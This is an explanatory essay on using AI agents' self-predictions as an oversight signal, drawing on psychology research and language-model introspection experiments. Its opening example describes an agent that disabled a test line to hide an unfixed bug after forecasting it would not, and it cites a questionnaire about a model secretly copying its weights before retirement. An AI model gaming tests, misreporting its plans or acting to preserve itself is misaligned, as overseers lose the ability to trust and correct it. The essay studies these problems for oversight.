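# Agents forecasting their own actions as a signal for oversight

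## What is an agent's forecast of its own actions, and why would an overseer want one?

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as a shell command or a file edit, and the program carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then proposes the next action. An overseer is a person or another program responsible for checking the agent's work, usually by looking at what the agent did. The overseer can also ask the agent beforehand what it is going to do. The answer is a self-prediction, which is a forecast by a person or model of its own future or hypothetical behaviour.

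Suppose a coding agent is asked to fix a login bug in a company's software. Before it starts, the overseer asks which files it will change, whether it will edit the tests, and how likely it is to succeed. Tests are small programs that check whether the code does what it should, and an agent that can't fix the bug can hide the failure by altering them. The agent names two files, says it will leave the tests alone, and estimates an 80% chance of success. Afterward, the overseer reads the log and finds that the agent changed three files. One is a test file in which it disabled a line, and the login bug is still there. The prediction-outcome gap is the difference between what an agent forecasts about itself and what then happens.

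Engineers have built parts of this arrangement. *EPISTEME* (Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness, the program that runs the agent's loop, which does not run a shell command until the model has declared which of seven types of act it is and given a reason. The harness then compares the files before and after the command. If the model declared the command read-only and a file changed, the declaration was false. The harness also flags every change to a protected file, such as a test, whatever the model declared, because an honest agent may have good cause to correct a wrong test and a reviewer should still see the change. Each declaration covers only one command. The planner in *Harness Handbook* (2026) covers more by listing the files to modify, add and remove, and a comparison of the old and new code shows whether the work followed the list. A separate agent does the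 editing, so the list is strictly a forecast of another agent's actions.

### Three kinds of forecast

The overseer's questions differ in what it would take to prove the answer wrong.

The question "Will you touch the tests?" concerns a single action on one occasion, so one log is enough to check the answer. Researchers mostly study such forecasts using short texts, which are easy to check. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, gave a model a hypothetical prompt and asked for a property of the reply it would give, such as its second character or whether it would favour the option that brings in more money. They then ran the model on the real prompt in a separate conversation. They asked for a property because a model forecasting its whole reply could be right by just answering the prompt. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) contains similar tasks. In some, a model forecasts the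 first, second or third word of its answer. In another, it states in advance the probabilities that a later run, with step-by-step reasoning, will give to the two sides of an ethical dilemma.

An overseer can ask an agent to forecast a behaviour rate, which is how often it does a given thing across repeated trials of one kind of situation. An example is "In how many of a hundred jobs like this would you edit the tests?" The overseer can't confirm or refute the answer from a single log. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measures such rates separately for each "condition" of an evaluation. In a test of caving to pressure, a condition is one exam subject, and the rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back. The model has to forecast a rate for each subject.

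The 80% was a success forecast, an agent's stated probability that it will complete a task correctly. That outcome also depends on the task's difficulty and on whoever grades the result. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, separate a model's capabilities, roughly what it would usually manage if it tried, from its propensities, what it tends to do. Success forecasts are mostly about capability and behaviour rates mostly about propensity, and there is no obvious reason why a model good at forecasting one should be good at forecasting the other. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, ask for the probability of success before the work starts, when the agent can read the code but not run or change it; a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through; and after a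 repair is finished, when only the verdict is left to forecast. They also put the question to a second agent built on the same underlying model, which is self-prediction in a slightly loose sense.

A forecast also differs from an explanation given afterward. Once the job is done, the overseer may ask why the agent switched off that line. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) calls questions about what a model will do prospective and questions about what it has done retrospective. A model answering a prospective question commits itself before the outcome exists, whereas it can fit a retrospective answer to the record. Much of a retrospective answer, especially the model's reasons, also can't be checked against any log. Statements made in advance share some of this problem. In the harness of Bobadilla and colleagues, the automatic check can compare a command's declared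 type with changes to files, but it has nothing to compare with the free-text reason.

### Why an overseer would ask

Asking an agent for a forecast takes seconds, while each coding job that Kaddour and colleagues used could run for up to about fifteen minutes, and measuring how often an agent behaves a certain way takes many runs. A forecast made before the work starts can also prevent a wasted run. If the agent gives itself a 20% chance of success, the overseer can give the job to someone else.

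An overseer can also ask for forecasts about situations that are hard to stage. The usual way to learn how a model behaves is to put it in a situation and record what it does. Blandfort and Pawar point out that such evaluations cover only a small fraction of the settings a deployed model may encounter, and that long jobs involving tools and several parties are expensive to construct and difficult to measure faithfully. Describing a situation in a paragraph takes almost no work by comparison, and the description can cover situations that nobody would want to create, such as an agent with unrestricted access to a hospital's live records.

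Asking a model for a forecast takes less work than running it as an agent, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young point out that a short description includes the decisive fact, which an agent at work would have to find. In their example, a model reads in a questionnaire that its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) will be retired tomorrow, and must answer whether it would secretly copy itself. The corresponding agent would receive the contents of an office workspace, in which a colleague's cheerful e-mail about the new version sits among lunch plans and a fire safety policy. The questionnaire also allows only a yes or a no, whereas the agent has a whole computer to act with. So a model may correctly forecast what it would do in the situation described, but the situation it later meets may be different.

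The third attraction is that an overseer can check a forecast. If an agent forecasts that a file will stay unchanged, the overseer can see whether it did, and over many jobs the agent builds up a track record. A model's claim to value honesty is harder to check because it is hard to know what would count against it. This attraction conflicts with the previous one, though, because overseers most want forecasts about situations that neither arise nor can be staged, and they can't check those forecasts. Relying on them because the agent forecast well in other situations is an extrapolation.

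### What a gap can mean

The agent working on the login fault said it would leave the tests alone, then edited one. The log is consistent with several different explanations.

The agent may have had poor self-knowledge. Perhaps it often edits tests when it gets stuck, and its answer didn't account for that habit. Or it may have lacked information about the task. For example, the test might have checked for a login format that the company dropped last year, which the task description didn't mention, so correcting the test was the right thing to do. The mismatch may also be due to chance. A language model normally draws each next word from a probability distribution, so the same agent on the same job may edit the tests in one run and leave them alone in the next. "No" can then be the best available answer and still turn out wrong. (To avoid relying on a single sample, *Training Language Models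 for Introspective Oversight* draws five replies to each prompt and bases its training questions on what is typical of them.) Or the agent may have already intended to edit the tests when it said it wouldn't. Finally, it may have answered according to its plan at the time, then taken a shortcut halfway through because the repair was harder than expected.

Knowing why the forecast was wrong doesn't settle whether the edit was misbehaviour. Misbehaviour here means action against the instructions or interests of those the agent works for, not honest failure. An agent may fail to predict its own cheating because it doesn't know its habits, or it may change course for a good reason. It can also misbehave without any gap between forecast and action, for example by announcing that it will switch off the test and then doing so. A gap is evidence of misbehaviour only to the extent that the overseer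 can show that innocent explanations are unlikely.

### How to score forecasts

Because a single gap between forecast and action can mean many things, researchers score forecasts in bulk. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of forecasts that came true, but it means little without a baseline. Binder and colleagues compare it with the score of someone who always guesses the most common answer. If a model continues number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, someone who always guesses "even" will be right 80% of the time without knowing anything about a particular sequence. The problem is worse for rare acts. If an agent edits the tests in three jobs out of a hundred, forecasting every time that it will leave them alone is 97% accurate but wrong in every case the overseer cares about.

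Forecasts of behaviour rates are usually scored by correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when situations with higher forecasts also have higher measured rates. Correlation ignores the level of the forecasts, so forecasts of 1%, 2% and 3% correlate perfectly with true rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. Blandfort and Pawar therefore also report the average size of the error and the average signed error, which is negative when forecasts are too low on average. They also correct for noise in the measured rates, which come from a limited number of trials. Because of this noise, even a perfect forecaster would fall short of 1, and its expected correlation is called the "noise ceiling".

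Probability forecasts can be judged on calibration and discrimination, which are separate qualities. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) defines both for models that estimate a patient's risk. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so about 80% of the jobs to which an agent gives an 80% chance of success should succeed. A common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts the forecasts into groups, takes the absolute difference between the average forecast and the observed success rate in each group, and averages these differences, weighted by group size. Discrimination is the ability to rank cases where the event happens above cases where it does not. Its usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is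 the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Random ranking gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The Brier score comes from *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), a paper about weather forecasts. For yes-or-no outcomes, it is the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. A forecaster who always states the overall frequency b scores b(1 − b), which is 0.25 for an event that happens half the time but only about 0.01 for one that happens once in a hundred, so a low score on a rare event doesn't by itself show skill. The score is also "strictly proper", which means a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probabilities.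 This makes it suitable as a training reward, and *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* uses it that way.

An agent's forecasts can be perfectly calibrated and show no discrimination, or the reverse. Suppose two agents, A and B, attempt the same ten jobs and succeed at the same four.

| Job | Outcome | A's forecast | B's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | 99% | 40% |
| 2 | success | 98% | 40% |
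| 3 | success | 96% | 40% |
| 4 | success | 95% | 40% |
| 5 | failure | 90% | 40% |
| 6 | failure | 88% | 40% |
| 7 | failure | 85% | 40% |
| 8 | failure | 80% | 40% |
| 9 | failure | 75% | 40% |
| 10 | failure | 70% | 40% |

A ranks every success above every failure, so its AUROC is 1, but it is very overconfident. Its average forecast is about 88%, while only 40% of the jobs succeeded. B forecasts 40% for every job, which makes it perfectly calibrated on these ten jobs but gives it an AUROC of 0.5. The Brier score reflects both calibration and ranking, and lower is better. B scores 0.24 and A scores 0.40.

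An overseer might well prefer A. Someone who had learned from experience that A fails whenever it states less than about 92% could send the last six jobs to a human and lose nothing. B's forecasts reveal how many jobs will fail and give no hint which. A's fault is also the easier one to repair, because an overseer can rescale its numbers without disturbing their order. No rescaling would help B. (Ten jobs are far too few to establish either property in practice.)

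### Where a forecast comes from

A good forecasting score doesn't show how the forecaster made its predictions. An agent that predicts it won't change the tests may be using information within itself, or it may be using general knowledge anyone could have, that coding agents usually don't change tests.

Introspection is learning about one's own states without observing one's behaviour or reading about it. Philosophers generally confine it to states that are present or only just past. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) gives the example that nobody can know by introspection alone that they will feel depressed in November if their candidate loses an election, though they may know how they feel about the election now. Predicting one's own actions therefore also requires inferring a later act from a present intention or inclination, and that inference can be wrong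 even when the introspection was sound.

Privileged access is information about oneself that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) divides the traditional idea into two claims, that knowledge of one's own mind is especially secure and that one sometimes gets it by a method nobody else can use. Binder and colleagues make the idea testable for language models by counting a fact as introspective if a model reports it correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data to learn from, does not. The test thus depends on cross-prediction, in which one model forecasts another's behaviour.

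Confabulation is giving a sincere but false account of one's own behaviour or reasons without realising that it is made up. *Stranger than Fiction* (Bortolotti, 2017) places the fault in the account's lack of evidence, since an unsupported account can still be true by luck, and distinguishes confabulation from lying by whether the speaker believes the account. It is unclear how far "sincere" applies to a language model. The distinction still matters to an overseer, because an agent that makes up a forecast and one that lies about its plans can produce the same mismatch between forecast and action in the log.

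## How well do people explain and predict their own behaviour?

Psychologists have long tested people's accounts of their own behaviour. In most of these experiments, a researcher secretly arranges one cause of a person's behaviour, asks the person why they acted as they did, and compares the answer with that cause. In fewer experiments, researchers ask people what they will do and then check whether they do it. Both kinds are relevant to agents' forecasts, because someone who can't tell what caused their recent behaviour has a poor basis for predicting what they will do next.

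### Reasons given afterwards

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. Someone asked how they came up with their mother's maiden name will probably say that it just came to them, but someone asked why they took a job will answer fluently. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that people know no more about the mental process in the second case than in the first.

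In one demonstration, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, was of the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when asked for a reason, and virtually everyone denied that it had affected their choice when the interviewer suggested it. In another experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such tasks, memorising the word pairs doubled the frequency of the intended answer ("Tide", in this case) from 10% to 20%. The students remembered nearly all the pairs but hardly ever gave them as a reason. They said, for example, that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it.

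A 1931 experiment by Norman Maier suggests that even correct explanations of one's own behaviour can be lucky. Participants had to tie together two cords that hung from the ceiling, too far apart to hold one and reach the other. Most of them couldn't find the hardest solution, which was to fix a weight to one cord and swing it. Maier then casually set a cord in motion as he wandered around the room, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Slightly less than a third mentioned his hint, and only after persistent questioning. Some participants had first seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the real one had played any part.

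People also misjudge what shapes their forecasts. Nisbett and Wilson asked 75 male students to predict how much electric shock they would take in an experiment. Some read a description that promised "no permanent damage", but this line made no difference to the predictions. Most of those who read it still said it had affected their prediction, usually by raising it, and those who hadn't read it tended to think it would have raised theirs.

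Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their behaviour by consulting a theory about why people act as they do. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the people there may have asked themselves why people enjoy parties, then quickly checked that no one they strongly disliked was there. Their answers are often right because such theories are often right. But an outsider who holds the same theory should do just as well, and Richard Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this.

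Participants read a long file about a woman applying for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five facts: whether the file described her as attractive, whether it gave her a superb academic record, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Readers rated the applicant on four qualities and then said how much each fact had influenced each rating. Because readers had different versions of the file, the experimenters could calculate the real influence. A group of observers, who never saw the file, answered general questions, such as how much knowing that someone was attractive would affect their liking for her.

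| Rating of the applicant | Correlation of readers' reports with real influence | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Readers knew what had affected their judgement of the applicant's intelligence, a trait for which everybody knows what ought to count. They knew almost nothing about what had affected their other ratings. Observers were about as accurate as the readers in both cases, and their guesses for intelligence correlated 0.98 with the real influences. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report is evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's. Binder and colleagues apply much the same standard to language models in a test where a second model tries to predict the first.

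The experiment is weaker evidence than its correlations suggest. Each correlation compares group averages over only five facts, so it can't show whether a particular reader who was put off by the coffee also said so. In a 1978 reply, Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected to the statistics in several of these studies. When they reanalysed the job-applicant data, they found clear evidence that readers had some access to their own reasoning. They also complained that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the "processes" that people supposedly can't report. They thought it more useful to ask under what conditions people have access than whether they have it at all.

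Nisbett and Wilson conceded that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. They also acknowledged that a shopper who cited the weave of the stockings might have been naming a real cause, even if position also affected the choice. Other shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. None of the studies tested people who had been told in advance to watch their own thinking.

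Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that verbal reports are trustworthy when people say what is already in their attention, as when they think aloud while doing a sum. Reports are much less trustworthy when people are asked about something that was never in their attention, because they then have to infer an answer. This is an obvious danger when people are asked afterwards why they did something. By this standard, an overseer would do better to ask an agent which file it is about to open than to ask afterwards why it opened it. However, the analogy may be weak, because a language model has no close equivalent of a person's attention.

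### Reasons for choices nobody made

It is hard to prove that a particular person's explanation of their own behaviour is false, because a cause that affected most people might not have affected them. Two lines of research avoid this problem.

The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga studied patients whose surgeons had cut the main bundle of nerves between the halves of the brain to control severe epilepsy. In these patients, each half sees only the opposite side of the visual field, and usually only the left half can speak. In the best-known case, Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken's claw to the left half of a patient's brain and a snowy scene to the right half. When the patient pointed to matching pictures, his right hand chose a chicken and his left hand, which the right half controls, chose a shovel, presumably for the snow. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with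 the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. He showed no sign of doubt, though the half of his brain that was speaking had never seen the snow. This is a very clear case of confabulation, but the evidence comes from a handful of people with very unusual brains.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, produced something similar in ordinary people with a card trick. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For six of the pairs, they then handed participants the chosen photograph and asked for a reason, but in three of those six the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the rejected one instead.

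Participants noticed at once in 46 of 354 such trials, or 13%. Counting those who said in a later interview that they had noticed something, the figure was at most 26%. Participants noticed somewhat more often when they had unlimited time to choose, but not when the faces were less similar. Johansson and colleagues call the effect "choice blindness". *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) tested it with jam and tea at a supermarket tasting stand. Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps, and no more than half even when bitter grapefruit jam replaced cinnamon-apple.

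The reasons that participants gave for choices they hadn't made are more relevant to an overseer than the missed swaps. Independent raters scored these reasons for emotion, detail and certainty, and found no difference from the reasons given for real choices. Some participants cited features that only the wrong face had, so their explanation couldn't have been about the original decision. Others described the face they had really chosen while holding a picture of someone else, which suggests that some trace of the original decision remained. Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that interviews with the participants afterwards counted against the possibility that some had noticed the swap but were too polite to say so.

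Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the face experiment, but for some choices a trained interviewer helped participants recall the moment of choosing and describe it step by step. With that help, participants detected 80% of the swaps. One reading is that people have access to their decisions but seldom use it. The interview may also have strengthened their memory of the chosen face, in which case the result would show little about access to reasons. *People confabulate with high confidence* (2021) suggests another way to reconcile such results with the evidence for accurate introspection. It links confident confabulation to decisions that had only weak support, such as a slight preference for one face, which gives a person little to report and little reason to doubt the swap.

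Either way, an explanation's fluency, detail and confidence are weak evidence that it is true. An experimenter could easily play the same trick on a language model by altering the transcript of its earlier answer and asking it to justify the altered version.

### Reasons people get right

The pessimistic findings come mostly from causes that people wouldn't regard as reasons, such as an item's position on a table. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, instead studied considerations that people weigh deliberately. Each participant made 100 choices between pairs of rental homes described by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards, participants said how much each attribute had mattered to them. The researchers fitted mathematical models to each person's choices to find the weights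 that best explained them.

The average correlation between the reported and fitted weights was 0.80 in one study of choices between homes and 0.86 in a second. It was 0.57 in a third study, where people chose between real films and had to watch the trailer of one they had picked. About half the participants in the home studies had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 without them. Participants were worse at saying how they had combined the attributes, for example whether they had ignored all but one or had just counted the attributes on which each home was better. Between 35% and 47% described their method entirely correctly, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

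Participants also described their own weights more accurately than observers did, which was the test Nisbett and Wilson had set. Morris and colleagues showed each observer all of one participant's choices and paid them for accurately estimating that participant's weights. These observers had much more information than the ones in the job-applicant experiment but still did worse than the participants, with correlations of roughly 0.63 against 0.80 for homes and 0.32 against 0.57 for films. Observers of similar age and background to the participant did no better than others, and participants with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate. Both findings count against the possibility that participants relied on private theories about themselves ("I'm the sort of person who would hate a small home") instead of introspection. The researchers think introspection is the more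 likely explanation but acknowledge that they haven't proved it.

The result surprised specialists. The researchers described the home study to 147 decision scientists, who predicted a correlation of 0.44 on average. Only three expected one as high as 0.80. But the set-up favoured accurate reports. The table spelled out every consideration, the stakes were low, and the researchers told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing. Accuracy also ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and nothing the researchers measured explained much of the difference. People's questionnaire answers about how much insight they had into themselves didn't predict their accuracy at all.

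People seem to be partly aware of the hidden influences that Nisbett and Wilson studied. In *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?*, Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues (2025) gave 727 people tasks that induce 11 well-known biases and asked how far each bias had affected them. The reports correlated with the measured effects at between 0.3 and 0.45, which shows much more awareness than the 1977 paper suggested but is still well below 0.80. In *Introspecting visual biases*, Perlmutter, Firestone and Phillips (2026) report that people can also introspect successfully on three visual biases, although most psychologists had assumed that people can't introspect on basic perception. The old claim that people don't know their own reasons now looks too strong, and how much they know depends on the kind of process and on the person.

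However, all of these participants were describing choices they had already made. Morris and colleagues point out that their results don't show whether people know what process they will use for a future choice.

### Forecasts of one's own good conduct

Understanding their present reasons isn't enough for people to forecast their behaviour, because the situation can influence them in ways those reasons don't cover. *Feeling "holier than thou"* (Epley and Dunning, 2000) compared people's forecasts of their own generous or public-spirited acts with their forecasts for their peers, and compared both with what people did. *The paradox of knowing* (Dunning, 2013) gives the figures for three of these acts.

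| Act | Forecast for oneself | Forecast for peers | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a daffodil for a cancer charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Vote in a US presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |
| Cooperate in a game where betrayal pays | 84% | 64% | 61% |

People knew roughly how often students buy daffodils but didn't think that rate applied to them. In two further studies, Epley and Dunning traced part of the gap to the use of base rates, meaning how often people in general do something. Participants readily used base rates to predict what others would do but were unwilling to consult them when predicting their own behaviour.

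People who say they will vote are much more likely to vote than people who say they won't, but outsiders can tell voters from non-voters about equally well. In one voting study, self-predictions correlated 0.51 with turnout, while forecasts by strangers who had five pieces of information about the person correlated 0.48. When the stakes are high and the outsider knows the person, the outsider's forecast can be more accurate. Dunning cites a study in which roommates and parents were better than students at predicting how long the students' romances would last.

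In one of his own experiments, he and Emily Balcetis described a scene in which a research assistant spills a box of jigsaw pieces in front of either one person or a group of three. Participants put their own chance of helping at about 90% in both cases, but expected other people's to fall from 72% when alone to 50% in the group. When the researchers staged the scene, the actual rates were 50% and 23%. Both sets of forecasts were too high, but the forecasts for others got the effect of the group nearly right, while the self-forecasts missed it. An overseer might care more about whether a forecaster captures the effect of the situation than about whether it gets the overall rate right, because a forecaster that predicts it will behave well with equal confidence in calm and tempting conditions gives no warning of which conditions are dangerous.

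The bias seems to depend partly on upbringing. At a summer school on Mallorca, children from more individualist countries such as Britain gave away far fewer sweets than they had predicted, while children from more collectivist countries such as Spain gave away about as many as they had predicted.

In the National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), the psychologist Simine Vazire proposes that people are better judges of their own inner states, such as how anxious they are, but that those who know them well are better judges of their outward behaviour, such as how funny or assertive they are. Nearly all the forecasts that an overseer can check are about outward behaviour.

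Outsiders lose their advantage in predicting a person's behaviour when nobody knows the base rate. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments at Yale in the early 1960s, an experimenter told participants to give a man in another room stronger and stronger electric shocks each time he made a mistake. The man was an accomplice and the shocks were fake. In the first version that Milgram published, 26 of 40 participants, or 65%, went on to the highest switch. Milgram later described the procedure to 110 psychiatrists, students and other adults and asked when they themselves would stop. All of them said they would stop before the end. Their predictions about other people were hardly better, as they expected only one or two in a hundred to continue to the last switch. Unlike the daffodil forecasters, who had seen charity drives before, they had never seen anything like Milgram's laboratory, and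 their general belief in human decency misled them about strangers as well as themselves. Forecasts about AI agents could easily fail in the same way in situations that no agent has yet faced.

### Forecasts of finishing

People can also overestimate their own competence when they forecast their behaviour. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) telephoned 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their theses and asked when they would submit. The students' best estimates averaged 33.9 days. They took an average of 55.5 days, excluding four who still hadn't submitted two semesters later. Fewer than a third finished by their best-estimate date, and fewer than half finished by the date they had predicted if everything went as badly as it possibly could.

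But the estimates correlated 0.77 with the actual times, so students who expected to take longer tended to take longer. In the terms used for agents, these forecasts had poor calibration and good discrimination. A supervisor who knew the usual overrun could have corrected most of the error by adding three weeks to every estimate. Asking students for pessimistic estimates worked less well. It reduced the optimism, but the typical estimate was still about 23 days off, the same as before.

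People keep underestimating how long their work will take even when they know they have done so before. Students in a classroom survey said they had finished about two thirds of their earlier projects later than expected. Buehler and colleagues explain this using Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's distinction between an inside and an outside view. Someone taking the inside view imagines the steps of the task and adds up the time. Someone taking the outside view asks how long similar tasks took. Planning tends to lead people to the inside view. Even when they look back, it is hard to say which earlier tasks count as similar. People also attribute past delays to one-off causes, such as a weekend visit from the in-laws, so those delays seem irrelevant to the current task.

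In later experiments, participants thought aloud while forecasting. They talked mainly about how the work would go and little about how similar work had gone before. When the researchers had people explicitly connect their past experience to the forecast, the optimism disappeared. Outside observers made more use of past experience and overestimated how long people would take. *Backward planning*, a later study of ways to make such forecasts more realistic, notes that researchers have since found the same underestimation of completion times in a wide range of personal, academic and work-related tasks.

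### From intention to action

Forecasting studies usually examine one act at a time. Many more studies have measured how well people's stated intentions predict what they do, mostly for behaviours such as exercise, medical screening and condom use. In 2002 Paschal Sheeran combined earlier meta-analyses covering 422 studies and found an average correlation of 0.53 between intention and behaviour, which means intentions explained about 28% of the variation in behaviour. About half of the people who intended to act didn't, but very few of those who didn't intend to act did.

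That asymmetry does not justify trusting every "I won't" from an agent. A person can fulfil an intention not to exercise by doing nothing, but a coding agent stuck on a bug may need effort to leave the tests alone. Its promise not to touch them is then more like a person's resolution to go running, which also takes effort to keep.

Intentions could also correlate with behaviour without influencing it much, for example because habit drives both what people say and what they do. In 2006, Thomas Webb and Sheeran therefore collected 47 experiments that had succeeded in changing people's intentions. A shift of 0.66 standard deviations in intention produced a shift of 0.36 in behaviour. Changing people's intentions does change their behaviour, then, but only by about half as much.

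How well a statement predicts behaviour also depends on its wording. Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein argued in 1977 that attitudes had seemed to predict behaviour poorly because researchers had been matching general attitudes with particular acts. They said an attitude predicts an act well when both concern the same action, target, setting and time. In a 1979 study, Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard asked married women about various attitudes and later checked whether the women had used the contraceptive pill over a two-year period. Use correlated 0.08 with attitude to birth control in general and 0.57 with attitude to using the pill in the next two years.

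This is a reason for the overseer in the login example to ask "Will you change any file in the test folder during this job?" rather than "Do you believe in honest testing?" But the first question covers less, because an agent can keep a promise about the test folder and still cheat somewhere else.

### Putting the same questions to a model

A researcher can use observers, as Nisbett and Bellows did, to test whether a model's forecast is really about that model. One way is cross-prediction, in which a different model predicts the first model's behaviour. The generic-agent question takes less work: the researcher asks the model how capable AI agents in general would behave in the same situation. If the answer matches the model's self-prediction, the self-prediction may still be accurate, but it need not draw on any self-knowledge. Models with unusual habits make the best test cases, because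 a general theory gives the wrong answer about them, just as it did about the readers' liking for the job applicant. A model that correctly describes its own odd habit must therefore have got the information from somewhere other than a general theory.

A test for self-flattery needs some acts that reflect well or badly on the forecaster and some that don't. *Quantifying accuracy and bias in motive introspection* (2023) applies this design to people, in five experiments with 2,191 participants. It compares how much people said they wanted various outcomes with the preferences their choices revealed, both when self-image was at stake and when it wasn't. If a model underestimates how often it would cheat but correctly predicts how often it would pick an even number, general ignorance of its behaviour can't fully explain the error. If it is wrong about both by a similar amount, there is no need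 to suppose that it is presenting itself in a good light.

The outside view is harder to apply to models because they differ from people in what they remember. A student who underestimates how long her thesis will take can remember years of late essays but ignores them. A language model normally starts a new conversation with no record of what it did in earlier ones. It can draw only on its training, which may include descriptions of other models, and on whatever the program gives it. Its forecasts may therefore be too optimistic because it has no access to its past, rather than because it neglects it. Buehler and colleagues could correct their participants' optimism by pointing them to experiences they already had, but an overseer would have to give the agent its own logs. This might well improve the forecast, but any other model could use the logs equally well, so a good score would no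 longer be a sign of introspection.

People can also misremember their own past opinions. In an experiment by George Goethals and Richard Reckman that Nisbett and Wilson describe, high-school students gave their opinions on busing children between schools to achieve racial integration. A week or two later they discussed it in groups where a well-prepared accomplice argued against them, and many changed their minds. The researchers then asked them to recall their original opinions and warned that they would check the answers. Students who had started out in favour remembered, on average, having been against busing. None said the discussion had changed their position.

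Models are much better subjects than people in one respect, because a researcher can restart a model from the same point as often as the budget allows and compare its forecast with how often it actually takes the action. Nobody can send the same person to the same charity stall a hundred times with no memory of earlier visits. Epley and Dunning could therefore compare forecasts with the behaviour of a whole group, but couldn't measure the chance that a particular student would buy a daffodil.

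## Can a model predict its next answer better than another model can?

The observers in the job-applicant experiment knew almost nothing about the people whose judgements they were guessing. Binder and colleagues instead gave their outside observer thousands of records of the behaviour it had to predict. Their experiment dates from October 2024 and its models are long out of date, but much of the later work on self-prediction in language models either uses its design or criticises it.

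### A model against a well-informed outsider

The researchers chose pairs of models with similar abilities and different habits, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 70B. They ran Llama on many prompts and recorded a property of each reply, such as its second character or whether the reply was an even number. They then fine-tuned Llama (trained it further) on 30,000 questions about what property its reply to a given prompt would have, each paired with the true answer.

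This training slightly changed how Llama behaved, so the researchers recorded the new version's behaviour and trained GPT-4o on it, with the same number and mix of questions as in Llama's training. GPT-4o therefore learned from the exact model it had to predict, which if anything gave it a small advantage.

Both models then forecast Llama's replies to kinds of prompts that were not in the training. For example, the training included predicting the second character of Llama's continuation of a Wikipedia sentence, while the test included predicting the second character of the next animal Llama would name in a list. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

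Before the training, models predicted their own answers about as well as someone who always guesses the most common one. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting itself from 32.6% to 49.4%.

| What the models forecast | Self-prediction | Cross-prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of Llama 70B's short replies | 48.5% | 31.8% (by GPT-4o) |
| Properties of GPT-4o's short replies | 49.4% | 36.6% (by Llama 70B) |
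| Whether Llama 70B changes its answer when a user hints or pushes back | 74.5% | 76.5% (by GPT-4o) |

The first two rows are most informative together. GPT-4o was the more capable model, so weakness can't explain its failure to predict Llama, and Llama's failure to predict GPT-4o shows that Llama wasn't simply better at this sort of question. A shortage of examples doesn't explain the difference either, because GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama hardly improved after 10,000 examples and levelled off at 35.2%. The older and weaker GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in predicting itself.

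The trained models could also predict, to some extent, how likely their second and third choices were. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. A perfect forecaster of the second character would give "a" a probability of 70%. In one such test, training Llama on its own behaviour cut the average error of these probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7, while cross-prediction training cut it only to 21.3. The training examples contained only the most likely answer to each prompt, so Llama can't have learned the probabilities from them.

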